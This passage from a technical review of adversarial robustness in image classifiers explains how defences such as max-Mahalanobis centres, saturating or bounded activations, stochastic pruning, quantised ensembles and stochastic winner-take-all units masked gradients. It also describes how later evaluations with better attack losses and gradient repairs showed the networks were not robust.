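| Targeted | MMC | 83.0% | 67.0% | 53.5% | 44.7% | 45.1% |
| Untargeted | Cross-entropy | 80.9% | 69.4% | 53.9% | 38.5% | 21.5% |
| Untargeted | MMC | 81.8% | 70.1% | 55.0% | 39.9% | 27.7% |

Training against untargeted attacks made the cross-entropy network more robust than training against targeted ones, and with untargeted training the MMC loss added only about one percentage point of accuracy at the usual budget of 8/255. The largest gain, 29 points, came at 16/255 with targeted training. Doubling the budget to 16/255 lowered that MMC network's accuracy under untargeted attack from 53.5% to 45.1%, while the matching cross-entropy network's accuracy fell from 47.8% to 16.0%. Training never covered the larger budget, so the MMC network's small drop is more likely to reflect the attack failing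 to find adversarial examples than real robustness.

#### More classes and deeper networks

On CIFAR-100, the MMC network classified 71.9% of clean images correctly, about as many as the cross-entropy network. Under 50-step attacks at 8/255, its accuracy fell to 15.1% (targeted) and 21.9% (untargeted), while the cross-entropy network's fell to at most 1% and 7.4%.

Pang and colleagues also trained the deeper ResNet-110 and concluded that the MMC loss, like adversarial training, makes better use of a larger network. On CIFAR-10, the deeper network was more accurate under both 50-step attacks, scoring 34.4% and 31.4%. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy was higher than the shallower network's under the targeted attack, at 23.7%, but lower under the untargeted one, at 16.5%. If each network is judged by its lower CIFAR-100 score, the deeper one gains little more than one point.

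#### The black-box test

To check for gradient masking, Pang and colleagues ran ten steps of the score-based attack SPSA on the CIFAR-10 network at 8/255. SPSA estimates the gradient more accurately with a larger batch, because it tries more random nudges per step.

| Batch size | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 57.0% | 69.0% |
| 4,096 | 41.0% | 52.0% |
| 8,192 | 37.0% | 49.0% |

With the smallest batch, SPSA was far weaker than PGD, which had reduced the same network's accuracy to 25%. With the largest batch, SPSA's figures nearly matched the 36.0% and 48.7% from 10-step PGD, and the paper presents this agreement as evidence that the robustness is real.

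The SPSA result is good evidence that the network's gradients are accurate, unlike those of k-WTA. But SPSA maximised the same loss as PGD, so any fault in that loss affects both attacks. If moving away from the true class's centre is a poor way to reach another class's centre, a better estimate of the gradient will not help. Accuracy was also still falling when the test stopped, and the last doubling of the batch size cut accuracy under the untargeted attack by another four points. Ten steps were too few even for PGD, whose untargeted attack cut accuracy by a further 11 points when given 50 steps.

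## Attacking networks trained with max-Mahalanobis centres

When a defence changes the training loss, Tramèr and colleagues first suspect that the standard attack loss, cross-entropy, no longer suits the network. They checked the logits of a CIFAR-10 network trained with the MMC loss and found that the largest tended to be near 0 and the others near −200, far more extreme than in an ordinary network. Gaps of this size can stop a cross-entropy attack before its first step. But the network's gradients are still sound, so an attacker can use them with a different loss. This makes MMC networks easier to attack than k-WTA networks, whose jumps spoil the gradient of every loss.

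### How the cross-entropy gradient vanishes

An MMC network learns features, not logits. Its logits are simply the negative squared distances from the feature vector to the centres:

$$z_i=-\|g(x)-\mu_i\|_2^2 .$$

If a feature vector lies exactly at the centre of its class, the true class has logit 0. The squared distance between any two of the ten centres is 222.2, so each of the other nine logits is −222.2. Real feature vectors lie slightly off their centres. One that is 90% of the way from the origin to its centre has a logit of −1 for the true class and −201 for each of the others, which fits what Tramèr and colleagues saw.

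With the feature at its centre, the softmax gives each wrong class the probability

$$p_i=\frac{e^{-222.2}}{1+9e^{-222.2}}\approx 3\times10^{-97}.$$

Neural networks usually compute in 32-bit arithmetic, where the smallest positive number is about $10^{-45}$. The computer therefore stores $p_i$ as zero and $p_y$ as exactly 1. The same happens whenever the true class's logit is more than about 104 above all the others. The cross-entropy gradient weights the true class's logit by $p_y-1$ and every other logit by its $p_i$, so the gradient is exactly zero. PGD moves each colour value according to the sign of its gradient, which is also zero, so the image stays at its random starting point.

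Rounding is the only obstacle. As Croce and Hein point out, the sign of a gradient does not in principle depend on its size. For an MMC network, the exact gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the feature vector is

$$\nabla_g L=2\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\,(\mu_i-\mu_y).$$

This is a weighted sum of the directions from the true centre to the wrong ones. When all the $p_i$ are tiny, the nearest wrong centre has by far the largest weight, so an attack computed in exact arithmetic would move straight towards it.

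The attack paper omits the squares from these formulas and gives the logits as $-\|g(x)-\mu_i\|_2$, but the network must have used squared distances, as Pang and colleagues do in their own definitions. The logits for the wrong classes are near −200. Unsquared distances would put them at −14.9, and $e^{-14.9}$ is about $3\times10^{-7}$, which 32-bit arithmetic handles easily.

The same problem occurs in networks that nobody had tried to defend. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell filled bubbles from empty ones on scanned ballots. The usual white-box attacks failed to fool three convolutional networks on every image, even with perturbations of unlimited size, because rounding had turned the gradients into zeros. *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating Point* (2023) deals with the same kind of error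 and notes that PGD with cross-entropy can greatly overestimate robustness.

### From 24% to under 0.5%

The extreme logits reminded Tramèr and colleagues of defensive distillation, an earlier defence that attackers had broken by dividing the logits by a large constant. They tried the same on the MMC network, and its accuracy under attack fell from 24% to 18%. Dividing by a constant does not change the network's predictions, so the attack's improvement suggested that the original version had been failing for numerical reasons. But rescaling alone was not enough to break the defence, since the network's accuracy was still 18%.

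The geometry of the centres suggests why. If the attacker divides the logits by 100, the wrong classes are only 2.2 below the true one, so each has a probability of about 5% and all nine have equal weight in the gradient. Because the ten centres sum to zero, the combined gradient moves the feature from the true centre straight towards the origin. All ten classes tie at the origin, but it is 10 units away, while the boundary halfway to any one wrong centre is only 7.45 units away. The attack therefore starts in a poor direction, though it improves once one wrong class becomes more probable than the others and gains weight in the gradient.

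Tramèr and colleagues then dropped the softmax altogether. They remark that the defence comes with a large amount of theory that an attacker can ignore, because prediction itself is simple: the network returns whichever of ten fixed points is nearest. Their final attack aims at those points directly:

1. Choose one of the nine wrong classes, $i$.
2. Run PGD within the budget to reduce $\|g(x')-\mu_i\|_2^2$.
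3. Check whether the network now gives a wrong label.
4. Repeat for the other wrong classes, and count the attack as successful if any run succeeds.

At a budget of 0.031, this reduced accuracy to under 0.5%.

The gradient of the new loss with respect to the feature vector is $2(g(x')-\mu_i)$, where $\mu_i$ is the chosen wrong centre, and it does not vanish at the start of the attack. When the feature is near its own centre, the gradient is about 30 units long, and a step against it moves the feature straight towards $\mu_i$. The gradient shrinks to zero only when the feature reaches $\mu_i$, long after the label has changed.

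### Were the original attacks adaptive?

The two papers disagree about the original evaluation. Tramèr and colleagues write that it contains no analysis of adaptive attacks and that its PGD attack maximised cross-entropy. But Pang and colleagues describe adaptive attacks in their main text and an appendix, and they used them for their MMC results. They also knew that cross-entropy worked badly as an attack loss. They trained a network with two-dimensional features on MNIST and plotted how the features of two images moved under attack. The features moved much more efficiently under attacks using the MMC loss than under those using cross-entropy.

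| | Pang and colleagues, untargeted | Pang and colleagues, targeted | Tramèr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Move away from the true centre | Move towards a wrong centre | Move towards a wrong centre |
| Targets per image | None | One | Nine |
| Steps | 10 to 200, of size 2/255 | 10 to 200, of size 2/255 | Not stated |
| Restarts | Several | Several | Not stated |
| Budget | 8/255 | 8/255 | 0.031 |
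| Accuracy left | 24.8% (50 steps) | 26.6% (50 steps) | Under 0.5% |

The original attacks were therefore adaptive but weak. The difference in budget is negligible, since 8/255 is 0.0314. More steps would probably not have closed the gap, because Pang and colleagues found that accuracy had levelled off by 50 steps. The objective and the number of targets more likely explain the gap.

Tramèr and colleagues recommend attacking with "consistent" losses, meaning that a higher value always makes for a stronger attack. The untargeted objective is not consistent. A feature on the boundary halfway to another centre has an MMC loss of 27.8, while a feature in the same direction as its own centre but twice as far from the origin has a loss of 50 and is still classified correctly. An attacker can therefore raise the loss well past the value at which the label could have changed and still fail. The objective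 also gives the attack a poor starting direction, because its gradient with respect to the feature, $g(x)-\mu_y$, is close to zero near the centre and points wherever the network's small fitting error lies.

The targeted objective has neither fault. It is the same as the one Tramèr and colleagues used, apart from a factor of one half, so the number of targets is the clearest remaining difference. If each attempt independently had a 26.6% chance of failing on any image, four attempts would all fail on $0.266^4$, or 0.5%, of images. Attempts on the same image are not independent, since some images are harder to attack than others, but the calculation shows that trying nine targets instead of one could account for the whole gap.

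Pang and colleagues had also written down a better untargeted objective. Their appendix defines

$$L_{\text{MMC}}(x,\tilde y)-L_{\text{MMC}}(x,y)=\tfrac12\,(z_y-z_{\tilde y}),$$

where $\tilde y$ is the wrong class with the nearest centre. Reducing this quantity moves the feature towards $\tilde y$ and away from $y$ at the same time, and it becomes negative exactly when the network makes a mistake. Apart from its sign and a constant factor, it is the margin loss that Carlini and Wagner had introduced for their attack. The appendix even calls it the optimal choice for making the classifier predict a wrong label. But Pang and colleagues used it only in their Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for small $\ell_2$ perturbations. Their PGD and SPSA attacks used the weaker objective.

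Tramèr and colleagues left readers to test whether PGD with the margin loss would bring accuracy towards zero. Croce and Hein ran that attack on a deeper MMC network, a ResNet-110 with a reported robust accuracy of 31.4%. PGD with 100 steps and five restarts reduced accuracy to between 0.47% and 1.88%, depending on the step size and whether it used momentum. An untargeted attack is therefore enough to break the defence if its loss compares the true class with a rival class.

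The defence's code may explain why the two papers disagree. According to the notes in *Max-Mahalanobis Training*, the code release by Pang and colleagues, the attack scripts use a software library that maximises softmax cross-entropy. To run the adaptive attack, the user must replace the loss by hand in one of the library's files. Anyone who ran the scripts unchanged would have evaluated the defence with cross-entropy.

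The source of the 24% accuracy from which Tramèr and colleagues started is also unclear. A cross-entropy attack should have left accuracy far higher, as Croce and Hein's did on the deeper network, where it stayed at 89.48%. The 24% may instead be the published figure, since Pang and colleagues reported 24.8% for their adaptive untargeted attack. If so, dividing the logits improved the cross-entropy attack by much more than six points. It is also unclear whether Pang and colleagues counted an image as fooled if any restart succeeded, or only used the restarts to check that their results were stable. Running their targeted attack against all nine wrong classes would show how much of the gap comes from the number of targets.

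### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

Croce and Hein designed a general remedy for badly scaled logits, the difference of logits ratio, or DLR, loss. Sort the logits from largest to smallest and write $z_{\pi_1}$ for the largest, $z_{\pi_2}$ for the second largest, and so on. Then

$$\text{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}} .$$

The numerator is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit, as in the margin loss. The denominator is the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the network is right, and becomes positive when a wrong class has the largest logit. To maximise it, an attacker has to close the gap between the two largest logits while the third stays lower, which favours changing the label over reducing confidence in general.

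Now replace every logit $z_i$ with $az_i+b$, where $a$ is positive. The constant $b$ cancels within each difference, and $a$ cancels between numerator and denominator:

$$-\frac{(az_y+b)-(a\max_{i\ne y}z_i+b)}{(az_{\pi_1}+b)-(az_{\pi_3}+b)}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}} .$$

The loss and its gradient therefore stay the same. For example, a network with three classes might have logits of 0, −200 and −222, with the first class being the true one.

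| Loss | Original logits | Logits divided by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | About $10^{-87}$, stored as 0 | 0.22 |
| Margin | −200 | −2 |
| DLR | −0.90 | −0.90 |

Changing the scale changes the margin loss but not the signs of its gradient, so this loss usually works too. Croce and Hein warn that an extreme scale could still mask its gradient. In their comparison across many networks, the margin loss was never more than five percentage points better than DLR but was up to 21 points worse.

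For attacks on a chosen class $t$, they use

$$\text{DLR}_t(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-z_t}{z_{\pi_1}-\tfrac12(z_{\pi_3}+z_{\pi_4})} .$$

The denominator uses an average because, with the original denominator, a target ranked third would make the numerator and denominator equal, and the loss would be stuck at −1. The untargeted formula needs at least three classes, so Mahmood, Verma and colleagues had to adapt it to their ballot bubbles, which have only two classes, filled and empty. Their version, which they describe as an untargeted form of the Carlini–Wagner loss, overcame the zero gradients.

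Multiplying the logits by a constant does not change the DLR loss, but other kinds of gradient masking still affect it. If a network rounds its logits, or if its logits jump as the input changes, as they do in a k-WTA network, the gradient of the DLR loss is as unreliable as that of any other loss.

### What AutoAttack found

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on two of the released MMC networks for CIFAR-10, one trained normally and one trained adversarially. The table compares both, at a budget of 8/255, with the standard adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues.

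| Attack | MMC, ordinary training | MMC, adversarial training | Standard adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.52% | 80.89% | 87.14% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 89.48% | 57.07% | 44.75% |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 0.00% | 43.50% | 44.28% |
| FAB, targeted | 0.00% | 44.06% | 44.75% |
| Square Attack | 35.82% | 49.73% | 53.10% |
| All four combined | 0.00% | 43.48% | 44.04% |

Without adversarial training, the MMC network had no measurable robustness. The cross-entropy attack had little effect, leaving accuracy at 85.58% even with five restarts. DLR and FAB, which both use gradients of the logits without a softmax, each fooled the network on every image. The 89-point difference between cross-entropy and DLR was the worst failure of any AutoAttack component across the 49 networks compared.

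Square Attack, which does not use gradients, left accuracy above the 31.4% that Pang and colleagues had reported for this network, even with 5,000 queries. An evaluator who ran only cross-entropy APGD and Square Attack would therefore have found no evidence against the published claim. On the k-WTA network, Square Attack had been the strongest of the four attacks. A black-box attack is a useful check for masked gradients, but when the loss is the only problem, a gradient attack with a better loss is much stronger.

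The adversarially trained MMC network's accuracy under attack fell from a reported 55.0% to 43.48%. Attacking with the cross-entropy loss again failed to reveal this drop, leaving accuracy at 57.07%, slightly above the original claim. Square Attack lowered accuracy more than the cross-entropy attack did, which is a common sign of gradient masking. On the standard network, the cross-entropy attack was the stronger of the two.

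Croce and Hein's tests with ordinary PGD show how much of this is due to the loss. They attacked the adversarially trained MMC network using three step sizes, each with and without momentum. Accuracy was between 56.0% and 56.2% in all six versions with cross-entropy, and between 44.4% and 45.8% with the margin loss. Switching to the margin loss therefore lowered accuracy by more than ten points, while changing the step size or momentum made a difference of less than two.

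The remaining accuracy of 43.48% is similar to the standard network's 44.04%, so the MMC loss gives no clear advantage here. But the comparison is not a fair test of the loss, because the MMC network is a ResNet-32 and the standard one is a much larger WideResNet-34-10, whose accuracy on unaltered images is also six points higher. A somewhat closer match is a ResNet-18 trained with a fast form of adversarial training, which has an accuracy of 43.21% under AutoAttack and 83.34% on unaltered images.

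Pang and colleagues had measured only about a one-point advantage for the MMC network over its cross-entropy counterpart on the same architecture. The stronger attacks later lowered the MMC network's accuracy under attack by more than ten points, so that advantage is weak evidence that MMC training improves robustness. A proper test would run AutoAttack on both networks. The released MMC network may also differ from the one in the original results, since its clean accuracy is 80.89% and Pang and colleagues reported 81.8%.

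### Distance between features and distance between images

The attacks leave the centres exactly where the designer put them, 14.9 apart. They succeed because the network moves features a long way in response to small changes in the image. How far it moves them can be measured as a stretch factor,

$$K=\frac{\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2}{\|\delta\|_2}.$$

Even when a feature lies exactly at its centre, the distance between centres guarantees the label against every perturbation of $\ell_2$ length up to 1.74 only if $K$ stays below the limit of about 4.3 derived earlier.

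Pang and colleagues reported an average Carlini–Wagner perturbation of 0.17, which suggests that the MMC network was far above this limit. A feature that starts at its centre has to move at least 7.45 units to change the label, so the network must have stretched a perturbation of 0.17 by a factor of about 44. Even for a feature that starts halfway to the boundary, the factor is about 22. The wide gap between the centres therefore gave the images very little protection.

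A smoother network could in principle map the training images to the same centres. If $K$ never exceeded 4.3, images whose features lie at different centres would have to be at least 14.9/4.3, or about 3.5, apart. This is not a demanding condition, since two images that differ by 0.1 in every colour value are 5.5 apart. However, the MMC loss alone does not favour a smoother network.

Adversarial training does favour it, because this training also penalises features that move under attack. The average Carlini–Wagner perturbation grew to 0.73 or 0.85 for the adversarially trained MMC networks, depending on the attack used in training. The same calculation gives stretch factors of about 10 and 9 respectively, or lower if the features start farther from their centres.

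These factors may still be too large for the guarantee, yet the adversarially trained network kept 43.48% accuracy under AutoAttack. The guarantee is much stricter than this attacker requires, because it covers every perturbation of $\ell_2$ length up to 1.74. That includes changing a single colour value from 0 to 1, which an attacker limited to 8/255 per value cannot do. A network that fails to meet the guarantee is therefore not necessarily vulnerable, but a designer who wants to prove robustness from the distance between centres also has to limit the stretch.

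## Other changes to activations: saturation, pruning, quantisation and local competition

Researchers have also tried activations that saturate, have a maximum output, drop units at random, round their output to a few levels or pick a winning unit at random. Most of the claims below are about networks trained in the ordinary way, so adversarial training cannot explain the reported accuracy. Some of these activations hinder attackers by making the gradient vanish, others make it change from one prediction to the next, and one barely affects it.

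### Saturating units

The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and is almost flat at both ends. A unit on a flat part is saturated, so small changes to its input hardly affect its output. Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, trained networks to keep their units saturated. They took the idea from the branches of nerve cells, which often behave like switches, and hoped saturation would stop many tiny changes to an image from adding up.

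Their method adds a penalty to the training loss,

$$\lambda\sum_l\sum_i\phi_c(h_i^l),$$

where $h_i^l$ is the input to unit $i$ in layer $l$ and $\phi_c$ grows as that input moves away from a flat part. For ReLU, which is flat below zero, $\phi_c(z)=\max(0,z)$. For the sigmoid they used its slope, $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$. The weight $\lambda$ starts at zero and rises slowly during training.

On MNIST, under FGSM with a budget of 0.25, the saturated networks did better than networks trained on FGSM examples:

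| Network | Ordinary training | Training on FGSM examples | Saturated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, fully connected | 0% | 81.7% | 94.4% |
| ReLU, fully connected | 0.4% | 91.0% | 94.6% |
| ReLU, convolutional | 5.6% | 83.8% | 98.5% |

Nayebi and Ganguli also tried iterative attacks. In one case they ran 30 million steps of gradient descent to turn a 3 into a 7, and the saturated network still did not give the wrong label. They took this as a sign of strength, but they had set no limit on the perturbation, so the attack could have succeeded by replacing the 3 with a picture of a 7. In another experiment they moved in a straight line from an image of a 3 to an image of a 7, and the saturated network's answer switched along the way. Images that would have fooled the network therefore existed, but the gradient did not lead the attack to them.

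Brendel and Bethge (2017) explained this result in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"* by training their own saturated sigmoid network and examining the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. More than 98% of the gradient's entries were exactly zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. For 97.9% of the images, every entry was zero, so FGSM returned the image unchanged.

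The zero gradients come from limited numerical precision. In 32-bit arithmetic, the sigmoid $\sigma(z)$ rounds to exactly 1 once $z$ exceeds about 17, so its computed slope $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$ is exactly 0. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of successive layers, so a zero slope at one unit removes the gradient along every path through that unit. The product of several very small slopes can also be too small to store.

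An attacker can avoid this problem by computing the gradient on a copy of the network with a lower gain, where the input of each sigmoid is multiplied by a constant below 1. In the original network, a unit with an input of 40 has an output of 1 and a computed slope of 0. With a gain of 0.1, the output is $\sigma(4)=0.982$, still close to 1, but the sigmoid's slope is now 0.018, which the computer can store. The attacker takes the FGSM step with the copy's gradient and submits the result to the original network. In saturated ReLU networks the softmax caused the problem, so Brendel and Bethge scaled down the last layer instead, much as an attacker can scale down the logits of an MMC network.

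| Saturated network | Clean | Plain FGSM | FGSM with repaired gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| ReLU | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

Brendel and Bethge had no access to the original code, so they could not rule out differences between their networks and the originals. Their networks did reproduce the reported behaviour, including the apparent robustness to FGSM, which a single repaired step removed.

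### A ceiling on each unit

Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017), in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, wanted to stop perturbations from growing as they pass through the layers. Their bounded ReLU behaves like ReLU up to a ceiling $t$ and is flat beyond it:

$$f_t(x)=\min(\max(x,0),\,t).$$

They set $t=1$ and combined the activation with noise augmentation, which trains the network on ten copies of each image with Gaussian noise added.

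Their theoretical argument compares two limits on how much a perturbation $\Delta x$ can change the output. For a ReLU network, the limit is $M\|\Delta x\|$, where $M$ is a product of constants, one for each layer, that depend on the weights. For a bounded network, it is $t\|\mathbf 1\|$ whatever the weights, where $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. But the second limit doesn't shrink with the perturbation. It allows every output to move through its whole range after an arbitrarily small change to the image, so it doesn't show that bounded networks resist small perturbations.

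The experiments gave the defence mixed support even before researchers tried to break it in later work. Under white-box FGSM on MNIST with a budget of 0.1, bounded ReLU raised the accuracy of a simple convolutional network from 73.9% to 87.7% but lowered that of a network with a shortcut connection from 61.9% to 58.5%. Zantedeschi and colleagues also measured the smallest FGSM perturbation that changed the label, relative to the size of the image. It was 0.202 for the undefended network, 0.440 with noise augmentation and 0.471 with noise augmentation and bounded ReLU together. They concluded that attacks on the defended network would become visible. They used the stronger Carlini–Wagner attack only to transfer examples from an undefended network.

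Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, re-implemented the defence and ran that attack on it without modification. The attack succeeded on every image. The table gives the average $\ell_2$ length of the perturbations for randomly chosen target classes.

| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 2.04 | 0.56 |
| Bounded ReLU | 2.14 | 0.58 |
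| Noise augmentation | 2.66 | 0.66 |
| Both | 2.58 | 0.67 |

Together the two changes lengthened the perturbations by 26% on MNIST and 20% on CIFAR-10, but the perturbations were no easier to see. Nearly all of the increase came from the noise. The gain had looked much larger under FGSM because FGSM moves in one fixed direction, and the smallest successful step in that direction can be far longer than the shortest successful perturbation in any direction.

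### Dropping units at random

Stochastic activation pruning, or SAP, changes a trained network only at prediction time. Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, start from game theory, where a player whose opponent knows their strategy often does best to choose at random. In each layer, SAP works as follows:

1. Give each unit $j$ a probability in proportion to the size of its value, $p_j=|h_j|/\sum_k|h_k|$.
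2. Draw $r$ units with these probabilities, allowing repeats.
3. Set every unit that never came up to zero.
4. Divide each remaining value by its chance of coming up at least once, $q_j=1-(1-p_j)^r$.

Suppose a layer has the values 6, 3 and 1, and $r=2$. SAP keeps them with probabilities 0.84, 0.51 and 0.19, and divides each value it keeps by its probability, giving 7.14, 5.88 and 5.26. This scaling leaves each unit's average unchanged, which is why SAP needs no retraining.

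Dhillon and colleagues tested stochastic activation pruning (SAP) on a CIFAR-10 network with 89.8% clean accuracy. FGSM reduced this to 56.4% by changing each colour value by 2 on the 0–255 scale. They report higher accuracy with SAP. Adding SAP to a network trained partly on adversarial examples raised accuracy under attack by 7.8 percentage points when the attack could change each colour value by up to 16, and by 7.9 points when the limit was 32. Ordinary dropout, which removes all units with equal probability, gave no similar improvement.

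Athalye and colleagues attacked SAP with PGD, averaging ten gradients at every step. They also had to fix the backward pass, where dividing by numbers very close to zero, such as a weak unit's $q_j$, made the gradients explode. Accuracy fell to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. Even when they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten, accuracy at 0.031 was below 10%.

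Averaging works so well here because of SAP's own scaling. The layer multiplies the value of unit $j$ by a random factor $m_j$, which is $1/q_j$ with probability $q_j$ and 0 otherwise, so

$$\mathbb E[m_j]=q_j\cdot\frac1{q_j}=1 .$$

If the attacker holds the draw and the scaling fixed on the backward pass, the average gradient through the layer matches that of the unpruned layer. The match is exact only if the later layers are linear, but it means the attacker is more or less attacking the original, undefended network.

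Athalye and colleagues write that Dhillon and colleagues tested only single-step attacks on SAP, but the SAP paper includes a plot for an iterative attack with averaged gradients. Averaging was therefore not new, and the later attack probably worked better because of the numerical repair or a larger number of steps. Athalye and colleagues also write that SAP drops units with a probability proportional to their size, which is backwards. This is probably a slip, since dropping the largest values would ruin a pretrained network, and they found only a slight loss of clean accuracy.

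### Rounding to a few levels

Low-precision networks store weights and activations in a few bits to save memory and computation. With $k$ bits, an activation $a$ between 0 and 1 becomes

$$q_k(a)=\frac{\mathrm{round}\big((2^k-1)\,a\big)}{2^k-1}.$$

An activation quantised to two bits can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Earlier studies had found quantised networks harder to attack, and one explanation was that rounding absorbs small changes. It does so only when the change does not cross a rounding threshold. An activation of 0.49 rounds to 1/3 and one of 0.51 rounds to 2/3, so rounding makes this change of 0.02 about seventeen times larger.

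Low precision also lowers clean accuracy. *EMPIR* (Sen, Raghunathan and Ravindran, 2020) therefore combines the votes of one full-precision network and two low-precision ones. In the CIFAR-10 version, both low-precision networks used 2-bit activations. They tested it with four white-box attacks, three of them with a budget of 0.1.

| Attack | Undefended network | EMPIR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 72.6% |
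| Carlini–Wagner | 13.4% | 48.5% |
| FGSM | 10.3% | 20.5% |
| BIM | 12.0% | 24.6% |
| PGD | 10.7% | 13.6% |
| Average of the four attacks | 11.6% | 26.8% |

Sen and colleagues present the average as the main result, but an attacker would choose the best attack, and under PGD the ensemble was only three points better than the undefended network. Other figures in the table suggest that the attacks were failing. FGSM, which takes one step, was more effective than BIM, which took 40. The Carlini–Wagner attack has no perturbation budget and should eventually fool a network on every image, but after 50 iterations almost half were still classified correctly. A budget of 0.1 is more than three times the usual 8/255, at which PGD normally reduces an undefended network's accuracy to zero, so even the 10.7% in the first column is too high.

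Tramèr and colleagues first suspected shattered gradients, because rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere. However, the released code already used a smooth substitute for rounding on the backward pass, as BPDA does. The original attack was also unusual in that it averaged the gradients of only the networks that had voted for the winning class. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the class probabilities of all three networks and ran 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy loss of that average, which reduced accuracy to 1.5% at a budget of 0.031.

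They knew their loss was imperfect, since the average also rewards fooling the third network even though two wrong votes are enough to change the decision. They planned to improve the loss if the attack failed, but the attack succeeded without this change.

### Local competition with a random winner

In a local winner-take-all (LWTA) layer, the largest value in each small block normally wins and the others become zero. Panousis, Chatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Local Competition and Stochasticity for Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning*, made the competition random. In a block with values $h_1,\dots,h_U$, unit $u$ wins with probability

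$$p_u=\frac{e^{h_u}}{\sum_v e^{h_v}} .$$

In a block with the values 1.7 and 1.1, the first unit wins about 65% of the time. The full method also randomly switches off connections or whole blocks, with probabilities learned during training.

The reported gains were very large. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031 and 200 steps of PGD, the full method kept 81.4% accuracy without adversarial training, while its ReLU counterpart kept 7.0%. Clean accuracy was 86.9%, so the attack apparently cost the network less than six points. A comparison on MNIST, at a budget of 0.3, separates the effect of competition from that of randomness:

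| Activation | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|
| ReLU | 8.2% |
| LWTA, largest value wins | 30.2% |
| LWTA, largest value wins, random connections | 89.0% |
| LWTA, random winner | 90.0% |
| LWTA, random winner and random connections | 93.5% |

Most of the gain appears as soon as any part of the network is random. That would be expected if the randomness were interfering with PGD, and the attacks did not average over it. This first paper also did not include a score-based or decision-based attack. It does show that the logits moved slightly and inconsistently during one PGD attack. Panousis and colleagues conclude that the attacker could not exploit the gradient, which also describes gradient masking. The Carlini–Wagner attack left 86.0% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly classified, even though, as they describe it, the attack has no limit on perturbation size.

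#### The tests with averaging

In a second paper, *Stochastic Local Winner-Takes-All Networks Enable Profound Adversarial Robustness*, Panousis, Chatzis and Theodoridis (2021) combined the random winners with adversarial training and reported 82.60% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. When they averaged 20 gradients at each step of APGD, AutoAttack's version of PGD, accuracy was 82.55% with the cross-entropy loss and 79.00% with the DLR loss.

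If these figures are right, a network trained on a single graphics card in 2021 exceeded the 74% that Bartoldson and colleagues later reached with far more computing power. Its clean accuracy of 92.3% is also surprising, because the same architecture with ReLU and the same adversarial training reached 85.4%. Robust training usually lowers clean accuracy, so a network that avoids this drop may have trained on perturbations that were hardly adversarial, because the training attack was failing too.

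AutoAttack is a weak check on a randomised network. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) points out that its standard version was built for deterministic defences. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) reports that the original code accepts an adversarial example after one wrong prediction, which a randomised network may make by chance and not repeat. The 2024 paper proposes running the network 20 times on each candidate and keeping the candidate on which its accuracy is lowest. AutoAttack's black-box component, Square Attack, also compares single predictions, so it can keep a change that only seemed to help because of random variation in the output.

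Averaging gradients can also miss part of the slope, as it does on a k-WTA network. Suppose a block has two units with values $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the next layer gives them weights $v_1$ and $v_2$. The first wins with probability $p$, so the block contributes $p\,v_1h_1+(1-p)\,v_2h_2$ on average. The derivative of this with respect to $h_1$ is

$$p\,v_1+p(1-p)\,(v_1h_1-v_2h_2).$$

An attacker who holds each draw fixed and averages the gradients gets only the first term and misses the second, which describes how $h_1$ changes the probability of winning. With values of 1.7 and 1.1 and weights of 1 and 5, the averaged gradient is +0.65, while the true derivative is −0.22. Whether this affected the published tests depends on how the code passed gradients through the random draw, which the second paper does not explain.

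An attack on other random defences shows how much averaging can miss. *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) tests PGD with averaging over the network's randomness, with smoothing over nearby images, and with both. On PNI, a defence that injects random noise into the network, the results on CIFAR-10 were:

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| PGD | 50.6% |
| With averaging | 49.1% |
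| With smoothing | 48.7% |
| With both | 34.8% |

Averaging alone barely lowered accuracy, but the defence was much weaker than this small drop suggested. Panousis and colleagues had treated a small drop under averaging as support for their own results. The smoothing paper also covers k-WTA and three more random defences, but not LWTA.

There appears to be no independent test of the random LWTA networks. *Rethinking Bayesian Learning for Data Analysis* (2022) repeats the AutoAttack figures but presents them as results for its own method. The obvious next test is the finite-difference attack that broke k-WTA, averaging many predictions at each noisy copy of the image. This attack doesn't need a gradient through the random draw, so it would include the missing term. Until someone runs it, 79% is a loose upper bound on robust accuracy.

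### Moved boundaries and spoiled gradients

An activation makes a network more robust only if it moves the decision boundaries farther from real images. For a randomised network, a class's region can be defined as the images the network assigns to that class most often. By this definition, stochastic activation pruning (SAP) should move the boundaries little, because it keeps the trained weights and each unit's average value. It mainly changes the gradient an attacker computes on any one run.

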